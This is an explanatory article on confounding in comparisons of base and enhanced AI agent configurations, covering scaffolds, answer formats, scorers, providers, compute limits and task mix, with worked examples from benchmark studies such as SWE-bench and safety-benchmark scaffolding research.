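# Confounding in comparisons of base and enhanced AI configurations

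## Base and enhanced configurations, and what counts as a real gain

The same AI model can score differently depending on how people run it. They can give it a task with a short instruction, or add tools, longer instructions, several cooperating copies, or more computing time. Developers, buyers and safety testers compare the plain version with the enhanced one to find out whether the addition helps, and by how much. A common problem with these comparisons is confounding, where something besides the addition differs between the two versions and also affects the score, so people wrongly credit or blame the addition for that effect.

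### One model, run two ways

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Vendors charge by the token. To open a file or run a program, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory and determines when to stop. Many authors call this a "harness". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that builds the text the model sees, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry.

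mini-SWE-agent is about as small as a scaffold gets. It gives the model one tool, the bash command line, and SWE-bench (2025), the project behind it, puts its main class at under 100 lines of code. The work runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the job, and the model replies with a command, say one that lists the files in a folder. That request is a tool call. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, and so on until the model finishes or hits a limit. A model at work in such a loop is an agent.

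Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, runs the same kind of loop but adds separate tools for searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions, and automatic shortening of the conversation when it grows too big. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

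They ran Opus 5.5 both ways on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) whose tasks are real issues from software projects. The agent changes the project's code, and the benchmark grades the change with the tests from the original fix (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). On the 391 tasks that every scaffold in the study completed, the model passed 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% inside Claude Code. The difference in pass rate is 2 percentage points ("points" from here on), or eight tasks.

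A configuration is one model together with everything used to run it: prompts, tools, control loop, compute limits and settings. Here the model with mini-SWE-agent is the base configuration, the plainer setup used as the reference, and the model inside Claude Code is the enhanced configuration. If the addition includes extra compute, such as longer reasoning, more attempts or parallel agents, the result is an intensified configuration. The provider is also part of the configuration and is easy to overlook. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, lists it as a separate factor because two services that advertise the same model may add different system instructions or handle long conversations differently.

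### The effect, and what else is in a raw difference

Was the 2-point gain real? To answer that, one needs to say what a real gain would be. Agents are erratic. The same configuration can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so what a task has under a given configuration is a probability of passing. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the base configuration passes task x, and p₁(x) for the enhanced one, with the model and all other conditions the same. The effect of the enhancement is then

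Δ = average over tasks x of [ p₁(x) − p₀(x) ]

Δ is the difference between a model's expected scores with and without the enhancement, on the same tasks and under the same conditions. Zhang (2026) calls this the total effect in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools for agents. Researchers can't observe this effect directly, because a run (one pass of a configuration over a task set) yields passes and failures rather than probabilities, and a benchmark contains only some of the tasks of interest.

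Δ also depends on the model and the kind of task. On eight symbolic physics problems, Menzo and colleagues found that specialised algebra tools raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, from 8% of trials to 79%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model from OpenAI, succeeded in every trial with only its built-in tools, so adding the algebra tools could not raise its score.

What a reader usually has is two published scores, S₀ and S₁, and their raw difference D = S₁ − S₀. Let E[D] stand for the difference that would come out on average if both sides repeated their procedures many times, flaws included. Then

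D = Δ + (E[D] − Δ) + (D − E[D])

The first bracket is the bias and the second is the noise. The equation is true by construction, and it is useful because the two errors have different remedies. More tasks and more repeated runs reduce the noise but not the bias, so even a very large comparison can give a precise but wrong estimate.

Zhang and colleagues cite two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 from a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 45.9% under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. They attribute the 9.5-point difference to the change of scaffold, and much of it may well come from that. But 9.5 points is the observed difference, D. To treat it as the real gain from the scaffold, Δ, one has to know that token limits, network access, retry rules and grading were the same for both, and that a second run of each would score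 close to the first.

Confounding is one source of bias. A confounder is anything besides the enhancement that differs between the two sides and affects the score. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the standard case for comparisons between models, where the prompts are the confounder and cause bias when they are not spread evenly across the models. The same problem can arise between configurations. Suppose the base configuration passes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and the enhancement changes neither rate. Each side is scored on a different cohort, meaning the set of tasks, users, repositories or dates behind its results. The base cohort is half easy tasks and half hard ones, so the base configuration scores 65%. The enhanced cohort is four-fifths easy tasks, so the enhanced configuration scores 80%. D is 15 points but Δ is zero, so the whole difference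 is bias.

Selection is another source of bias. It arises when something connected with success affects whether a result enters the comparison. Zhang discusses a study by Cho and Park of skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent can load when a task seems to call for them. On tasks where the agent retrieved a skill, it did worse than in matching runs with skills switched off. It still did better in those tasks than in runs where it had skills available but retrieved none. That second comparison could suggest that skills help, but the agent's own choices had split the tasks into two groups that differed substantially in difficulty.

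Sampling noise has two sources. The first is the choice of tasks, since a benchmark's tasks are a sample from a larger population of possible tasks. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its formulas for analysing model evaluations on this idea. The second is the agent's behaviour, which can vary between runs on the same task. Liu and Han observed this second kind of noise when they ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three scaffolds on 445 tasks. The three pass rates were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but when they repeated the run with nothing changed, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind the scaffold OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant within the second run, so anyone who saw only that run would have reported a scaffold effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

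The 2-point difference for Opus 5.5 looks fragile. Liu and Han's 90% interval for it runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points, and the lead is not significant after they correct for multiple comparisons. Claude Code had no lead on the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks. It passed 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs, and mini-SWE-agent passed 37 in one run. Any benefit to this model appears small and could be zero.

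### Three questions behind one word

Even a large, unbiased difference can leave people arguing, because "gain" may refer to any of three claims:

- The whole package scores higher than the base configuration.
- The package scores higher than the base configuration at equal cost.
- The mechanism that its makers describe is what raises the score.

In another invented example, with numbers large enough for noise not to matter, a scaffold makes the model check its work against a list of common programming errors and then try again. The base configuration passes 60% of tasks and the scaffold passes 66%, but the scaffold uses twice the tokens. When the team lets the base configuration use the same number of tokens on a plain second attempt, it also reaches 66%, so the scaffold has no advantage at equal token use. Finally, the team keeps the retry but replaces the checklist with irrelevant text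 of the same length. The score stays at 66%, so the advice about programming errors did not cause the gain. The scaffold shows a gain in the first comparison but not in the other two, and all three results are correct.

Something close to the first two answers has occurred in practice. Zhang describes work by Hajimiri and colleagues on agents that operate websites, in which the gains from giving an agent extra know-how during the task could disappear once the plain agent was allowed 15 steps instead of 10. The control was approximate, because a cap on steps does not match spending exactly and the plain agent also received a trimmed version of each web page.

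Whether extra compute counts as a confounder depends on the claim being made. Zhang holds, and this seems right, that for someone deciding whether to switch a module on, the additional tokens are part of the effect because they come with the module. For someone with a fixed budget, the same tokens are a confounder. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, arguing that evaluators should declare beforehand which components belong to what they are testing. They treat any other material difference as an uncontrolled confound unless the evaluators set out to vary it.

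The third claim needs evidence of its own. Zhang notes that capping the budget changes the comparison but does not by itself isolate how a module works. A package can lose its advantage at equal cost even though its mechanism is useful, if that mechanism is expensive. A package can also win on cost for reasons unrelated to its headline feature. Removing a feature is one direct check. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks, so those tools probably contributed little to its pass rate there.

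### Hidden gains and elicitation

Bias can also be negative. Suppose the enhancement adds 10 points on both easy and hard tasks to the earlier configuration, which passes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. People who have the better tool tend to bring it harder work, so 70% of the enhanced configuration's tasks are hard. It scores 65%, the same as the base configuration on its even mix. Δ is 10 points and the bias is −10, so the published scores show no difference.

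Poor set-up can hide much more than that. Liu and Han point to a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who tried only the minimal adapter would have dismissed the scaffold. A benchmark's own scaffold and scorer can also hide differences entirely. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) is an audit of a published tool-use benchmark by the people responsible for that benchmark. The benchmark's fixed scaffold made the critical decisions itself, and its scorer graded the format of answers, so a script containing no language model tied with the best models available. Fixing the scorer alone left every model tied. In a setup like that, a better model or prompt can barely affect the score.

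The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so as to measure them at the level relevant to the evaluation. The document warns that testers may underestimate abilities that a model does not display under default settings, or may overfit, tuning the setup so closely to particular test items that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques, which include better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of agents that criticise one another. The same additions turn a base configuration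 into an enhanced one, but in elicitation the tester uses them as a means of learning about the model.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on its configuration. Lewis limited a model's working memory to 20,480 tokens and gave it 169 coding tasks, with 480 seconds for each attempt. With the full conversation in time order, the model completely solved 43 tasks. With a scaffold that shortened old tool outputs as memory filled and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself, it solved 72. Lewis deliberately made the memory tight, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about normal use. Still, a tester who had tried only the first setup would have measured a success rate of 25% and missed that the model could reach 43% with the scaffold.

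### Who relies on these comparisons

Buyers are one group that uses these comparisons. Dan and colleagues note that practitioners choose both models and scaffolds by benchmark score, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. The risk for buyers is mostly that they pay for something that brings no benefit. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that a solved task cost 4.28 yuan under Claude Code and 1.36 under OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. Buyers mostly don't need to know why a package works, but researchers do, because they want to build on the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues worry that crediting gains to the wrong component misdirects funding and effort.

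For safety evaluators, the opposite mistake, missing a real gain, is the greater risk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) observes that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. A malicious user may later find a gain that the testers missed. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation. The code lists scaffolding and tools among these methods.

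METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete. It runs the models in scaffolds built in-house, and sceptics suspected that the same models would perform better in commercial products. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a staff member also ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, and neither product appeared to outperform METR's default scaffolds.

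## Making the two configurations equal in everything but the enhancement

Measuring the effect Δ requires keeping everything except the enhancement the same, which is hard. Replacing one scaffold with another can also change the wording of the question, the way the answer reaches the scorer, and even the company that runs the model. A tester has to decide which of these changes belong to the enhancement and prevent the others.

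Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, had to decide what to equalise when they compared seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 coding tasks. They gave every scaffold the same task prompt, starting code, one-hour limit and final tests. Each task ran in the same container, a sealed software environment with its own files, and they blocked internet access except to the model. They did not equalise the scaffolds' own system prompts, tool definitions, memory policies or stopping rules, since a scaffold largely consists of those. Someone who wanted to test only a new memory policy would have to hold the other three constant as well.

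A tester should fix or record at least the seven items below. Most mismatches are visible in the logs if the logs contain every call to the model, not just the final answers.

| Item | How a mismatch shows in the logs |
|---|---|
| Model version | The model name returned with a reply differs from the one requested, or changes partway through |
| Reasoning setting | Low and high settings produce similar token counts and similar scores |
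| Tool set | The two sides start with different tool lists, or the tool under test has no calls |
| Answer format | Answer options appear in one side's prompts and not the other's, or the scorer fails to read more of one side's replies |
| Adapter to the benchmark | Many submissions fail before any test of their content begins |
| Time and memory limits | Timeouts, killed containers or replies that stop exactly at a token cap are more common on one side |
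| API provider (the company that runs the model and answers requests to it) | Rate-limit errors, empty replies, or replies that end well short of the requested limit |

Token budgets belong in the records too, although whether to equalise them depends on the claim.

### A scaffold that lost the answer options

Answer format is easy to change without noticing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most detailed example. It examines whether models' scores on safety benchmarks hold up when the models run inside scaffolds. Six models each responded to 2,617 test items in four configurations, giving 62,808 responses. The models, in their February 2026 versions, were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice: BBQ, on social bias; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and a set on sycophancy,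 the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth combined prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether models refuse the right requests.

The four configurations were:

- Direct: a single call containing the question.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's text.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
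- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the results.

Gringras preregistered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting the data. The plan included an equivalence bound of 2 points in either direction. Gringras lists the departures from this plan. The original sycophancy items turned out to test factual recall, so Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the old items as a control. Gringras also added Mistral late and changed the main statistical model. A configuration error capped output at 1,024 tokens everywhere, although the plan had allowed the scaffolds 2,048.

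Gringras excluded 2,696 responses, including 625 empty ones and 2,000 that turned out to have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and analysed the remaining 60,112. A script scored 81% of these by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the rest after software had removed traces of the scaffold and of the tested model's identity, so that the judge could not favour one configuration.

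Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under multi-agent and 68.6% under map-reduce. ReAct and multi-agent stayed within the 2-point bound. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the drop was still 5.6 points with that model's results excluded.

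The scaffold's handling of BBQ-style items is a reason to doubt that splitting up questions makes models less safe. Such an item gives a short passage about two people and asks which of them did something. In one example, the options are (A) Robert, (B) Not answerable and (C) Margaret, and B is correct because the passage doesn't give enough information to tell.

1. The scaffold sends the passage, the question and the options to the model and asks for a list of sub-tasks.
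2. The model writes sub-questions, perhaps one about the relevant facts in the passage and one about who is responsible. It usually leaves the options out.
3. Each worker, a separate call to the same model, receives its sub-question without the original item. It answers as though the question were open-ended, with no reminder that "not answerable" is a possible reply.
4. The reducer, the final call, receives the workers' answers together with the original question and its options, and picks a letter.
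5. The scorer compares that letter with the key.

Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to check what reached each call. Answer-option markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step (some items have no options), but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. So the workers were mostly answering a different kind of question from the one in the direct configuration, and only the reducer received the original question.

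Gringras then restored the options by adding them to every worker's prompt. Five of the models answered 200 items, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA, with these numbers of safe or correct responses:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
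| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 good responses, and restoring the options brought back 103, or about 60%. The figures for single models are rough. For example, GPT-5.2's 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery.

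Two smaller tests make it less likely that extra steps alone caused the loss. Asking models to reason at length, with the question left whole, changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items. DeepSeek V3.2 also answered 50 BBQ items through a map-reduce chain from the LangChain framework, in which workers also see the original question. Its score fell by 4 points, compared with 28 points on the same items with Gringras's version.

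Open-ended answering can't be harmful in itself, though. In a separate test, Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the models scored higher on the open-ended form of all three safety benchmarks in that test. On BBQ, for example, the score rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. My best reading is that the harm comes from a mismatch, in which workers prepare material for one kind of question and the reducer has to use it for another, but Gringras did not isolate the mechanism.

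Gringras calls the 7.3-point loss operationally real, since anyone who runs these models in this scaffold on these benchmarks will see it. The loss is a fair estimate of the effect of the scaffold as a whole, but it is weak evidence that delegating work makes a model less safe, because restoring a few lines of text removed much of the loss.

### The same error as an apparent gain

A change of format can also raise a score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gringras's five models got 85.4% of items right in multiple-choice form and 76.2% in open-ended form. If a base configuration asked the questions in open-ended form and an enhanced one used a prompt template that listed the options, the enhanced configuration would lead by about 9 points even if the rest of the scaffold did nothing. On sycophancy the gap reverses: the models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice responses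 and 53.3% of open-ended ones. A scaffold that only let the model answer in free text would appear to gain almost 20 points. Some of that gain would come from the scoring, because a script graded one format and a model graded the other.

Gringras's main data contain an apparent gain of this kind. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which a developer could easily have presented as a benefit of delegation. But the sub-questions often left out the user's politics, values and opinions, which supply the pressure to agree. Llama 4 gave non-sycophantic answers 35.8% of the time when these details were missing, but only 12.4% of the time, close to its direct rate, when they were included. This suggests that the scaffold removed part of the test, but doesn't prove it, because the model wrote the sub-questions itself and the two groups of items may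 differ in other ways.

Opus 4.6 instead fell from 49.0% to 32.2% on the same benchmark. The average over all five models with usable data changed by only 0.4 points, so neither change is visible in it.

The tester runs the same check for a loss as for a gain, comparing the full text that reaches the model on each side, including every sub-call, to find anything present on only one side. If something is missing, the tester restores it and reruns the comparison.

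### Getting the answer to the scorer

Even when both sides receive the same question, the scorer may parse one side's answers less accurately. Gringras also tested some commercial and open-source agent frameworks with a scorer that looked for a single capital letter. When a reply began with words like "I can determine", the scorer took the pronoun "I" as the answer. Replies from OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765 characters, while those from another framework, CrewAI, averaged one character. This difference produced a 48-point gap between their scores on factual questions. The gap fell to 15 points once Gringras restricted the scorer to valid letters, and formatting still accounted for the rest.

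A second fault was even easier to mistake for a finding. The loading code had left the answer options out of the prompts for bias questions, so the models were never shown "unknown" as a choice. Every model in all three frameworks therefore chose it exactly 0% of the time, which looked as if the frameworks had made the models prejudiced. Gringras found both faults by reading prompts and replies. The planned reanalyses under different statistical choices had not revealed the first.

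Keyword scoring can similarly favour one side. Gringras at first identified refusals by their wording, which tended to mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. Compared with scoring by the judge model, this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The adapter is often the weak point with coding agents. Zheng and colleagues tested the OpenClaw scaffold with the model GLM 5.1 and two adapters. The minimal adapter placed OpenClaw in the test environment, sent it the task and relied on the model to write a patch, a text file that specifies which lines of code to change. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, and the benchmark software generated the patch from the edited files.

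OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the 350 tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one, averaged over three runs each. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, the figures that Liu and Han cite.) In the logs, 69.1% of patches failed to apply to the code with the minimal adapter, compared with fewer than 1.5% with the full one. Of the patches that did apply, roughly 63% solved the task with the minimal adapter and about 72% with the full one. So most of the 52-point difference came from patches that could not be applied. The remaining difference is hard to interpret, because tasks with usable patches may have been easier.

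If only one side of a comparison has a well-built adapter, a difference of this size could be mistaken for a scaffold gain or could hide a real one. It seems sensible to run a few tasks on each side before comparing scores, to confirm that the scorer can read nearly all the submissions.

### Tools on offer and tools in use

When the enhancement is a single tool, the other tools should be the same on both sides. One comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, gave its two sides unequal tool sets. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that changing a coding agent's tools altered how it reached its answer and the cost, but not the answer itself. It contrasts this with an earlier test of the scaffold SWE-agent, in which purpose-built editing tools beat a plain command line for models of late 2024. Unequal tools may therefore matter less to the pass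 rates of newer models, though they can still distort a comparison of cost.

A tool's presence in the settings is also poor evidence that the agent used it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two studies by one team on whether a retrieval tool helps an agent. The studies selected tasks differently and were not equally strict about making the agent use the tool, so "with retrieval" meant different things in each. The agent finished one task without using the tool, even though the task had passed every check the team made in advance. Both configurations had in effect received the same treatment, and the team removed the task from the comparison.

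Whether to remove tasks on which the agent didn't use the tool depends on the question. A buyer who wants to know the effect of making the tool available needs those tasks included, even if they are half the total. A researcher studying the effect of using the tool has a reason to exclude them, but then the agent's choices determine which tasks count. The comparison of retrieved and unretrieved skills had the same flaw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats the exclusion rule as a filter that needs the same safeguards as any other filter applied after the fact. Logging the number of tool calls for every task at least makes both analyses possible.

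Tools can change the task itself. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces nine biosecurity tasks, including two matched pairs that test the same scientific content with and without a requirement to run code. Some models scored close to the maximum without code and close to the minimum with it, and the ranking of models could flip. A tester who saw only the version with code might have concluded that a model lacked the biology knowledge when its difficulty was with running code. Giving models a tool interface also triggered refusals that disappeared when the tools were removed. On tasks that depended mostly on reasoning, code tools could hinder models.

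The paper has only two pairs and calls its evidence preliminary, but its design is useful for comparing configurations. If the base configuration can answer in words while the enhanced one must write a program, the difference in scores reflects both the tool's help and the burden of using it. Letting both configurations answer in the same form, with the tool optional, avoids this problem. Refusals need their own label in the records, or they will look like wrong answers.

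### The model behind the name

Gringras's 2,000 excluded responses show how the model itself can differ. The study called for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy items. The record of which model had served each request made this clear, though it would not have been obvious from any score. Gringras dropped Gemini from that benchmark.

The same version of a model can score differently depending on the provider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs independent benchmarks, tested the same open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with two providers and below 40% with two others.

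Epoch AI traced the differences to several faults. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated replies, and some enforced a lower token cap than they advertised. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so the 40-point spread overstates what a careful tester would see. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem for anyone testing a scaffold in the week of a model's release.

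One of these faults could hide a gain completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has three reasoning levels. When requests for it went to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, Bedrock did not receive the correct level, and the model performed the same at all three. A comparison of high and low reasoning would therefore have shown no benefit from the higher setting. Comparing reasoning-token counts is a quick way to check for this fault, since a higher setting should normally use more tokens.

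The software interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI relays a report from the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of tool use with simulated customers, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one. By comparison, changing the prompt and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, moved gpt-oss between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a range that could be due to chance with so few questions.

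A commercial product like Claude Code may call its vendor's own service while the tester runs the base configuration through a third party, and part of any lead would then come from the service. In Gringras's study, 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice replies were unreadable through OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% through either of Google's own services. The simplest remedy is to send both configurations through the same provider and interface over the same period, alternating between them so that an outage affects both. The token caps still need checking even then.

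### Time, memory and the machine

The performance of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

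Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1% but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain less than half of that increase. The rest came from approaches that the extra resources made possible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the agent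 has written any of the solution, although a method that uses less memory exists.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the service, but has not measured this.

Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, and to choose them so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard leads below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their setups. That warning would apply to the 2-point difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on Opus 5.5 if the two had run on different machines.

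Identical limits can still be unfair to an enhanced configuration that runs long test suites or several agents at once, because it will reach a memory cap more often than a plain one. Suppose the cap kills 7% of the enhanced configuration's attempts and 1% of the base's, and half of the killed attempts would otherwise have succeeded. The enhanced configuration loses 3.5 percentage points and the base loses 0.5, so the comparison understates the enhancement's benefit with ample memory by 3 points. The lower figure is the right one for a user whose machines have the same cap. Anthropic's experiment varied the resources with a single scaffold, so it does not show how large this imbalance usually is in practice.

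Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous resources, looked for settings that no longer affected the results, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. The version numbers now also show which old results remain usable. When the first number changes, testers must rerun everything. When the second changes, they can regrade existing attempts, and when only the third changes, they can keep their results. Version 4.0 altered both the resources and the task set, so testers can't compare an enhanced score from 4.0 with a base score from 3.0.

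## Comparing on the same tasks and the same users

Two configurations can use the same model, identical machines and the same scoring, and still get different scores because they worked on different tasks. This is normal outside benchmarks, where people decide which tool to use for each job. A company's records therefore mix the effect of the tool with the effect of those decisions.

### How the mix of tasks creates a gap

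Suppose a company used a base configuration on 100 tasks and an enhanced one on another 100. Both solve 30% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, so the enhancement does nothing. But the staff gave most of the hard tasks to the base configuration and most of the easy ones to the enhanced one.

| | Base configuration | Enhanced configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks solved | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
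| Easy tasks solved | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All tasks solved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The enhanced configuration leads by 30 points overall, yet it has no lead on either hard or easy tasks. Statisticians call comparing within groups like these stratification. If the company wants a single figure, it has to give each group the same weight in both configurations' averages. With half the weight on hard tasks and half on easy ones, both configurations score 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%.

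The same arithmetic works for any grouping. Let w₀ₖ and w₁ₖ be the shares of the base and enhanced sides' tasks that belong to group k, and p₀ₖ and p₁ₖ the two pass rates in that group. Then

S₁ − S₀ = Σₖ w₁ₖ (p₁ₖ − p₀ₖ) + Σₖ (w₁ₖ − w₀ₖ) p₀ₖ

The first sum is the difference within groups, which is zero here. The second is the contribution of the mix, (0.2 − 0.8) × 30 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 80 = 30 points. With two groups, this equals the difference in shares (0.6) times the difference in pass rates (50 points), so the distortion is small if either difference is small.

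Stratification makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The enhanced configuration had only 20 hard tasks and the base only 20 easy ones, so with ordinary sampling noise the 95% interval would extend about 15 points either side of the stratified estimate. That is precise enough to show that a 30-point gain is false, but not to detect a real gain of 5 points.

### Pull requests from different agents and projects

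Public software projects provide plenty of real data with this problem. Coding agents now open many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or close. The studies below compare commercial products with one another, or agents with humans. None adds an enhancement to a fixed model, so they illustrate the bias but don't measure the effect of any scaffold.

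*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine maintenance changes but 55.4% of performance improvements. The agents also did different kinds of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

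The distortion here is probably small, although the comparison resembles the invented example. Maintainers accepted 66.0% of fixes and 66.1% of features, so an agent's mix of the two hardly affects its overall rate. Documentation had a much higher rate, 82.1%, but its share of an agent's pull requests ranged only from 8.6% to 16.9%, a difference that would change the overall rate by little more than a percentage point. Task type therefore can't explain much of Codex's 16-point lead over Devin (77.9% against 61.6%). The order reversed for changes to tests, where Devin had 64.7% and Codex 59.6%, but the reversal was not significant after correction for 64 comparisons.

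The choice of pull requests mattered far more. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used nearly all of the 33,596 pull requests in the same dataset. Its acceptance rates, averaged over task types, were 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot, a gap of 38 points. In the filtered data, the rates were 77.9% and 68.0%, a gap of 10 points.

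The filter kept 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's. Pull requests still open also count against an agent in the larger study but do not appear in the smaller one. Neither gap is correct for every purpose. A team that reviews every change would learn more from the filtered sample, although its selection of Codex's work may be unrepresentative.

The project that receives the work is another confounder. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined how long agents' pull requests waited to be merged or closed in 392 repositories, each of which stores a project's code and its history. Russo estimated that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waiting time, after adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and repository attributes such as popularity and age.

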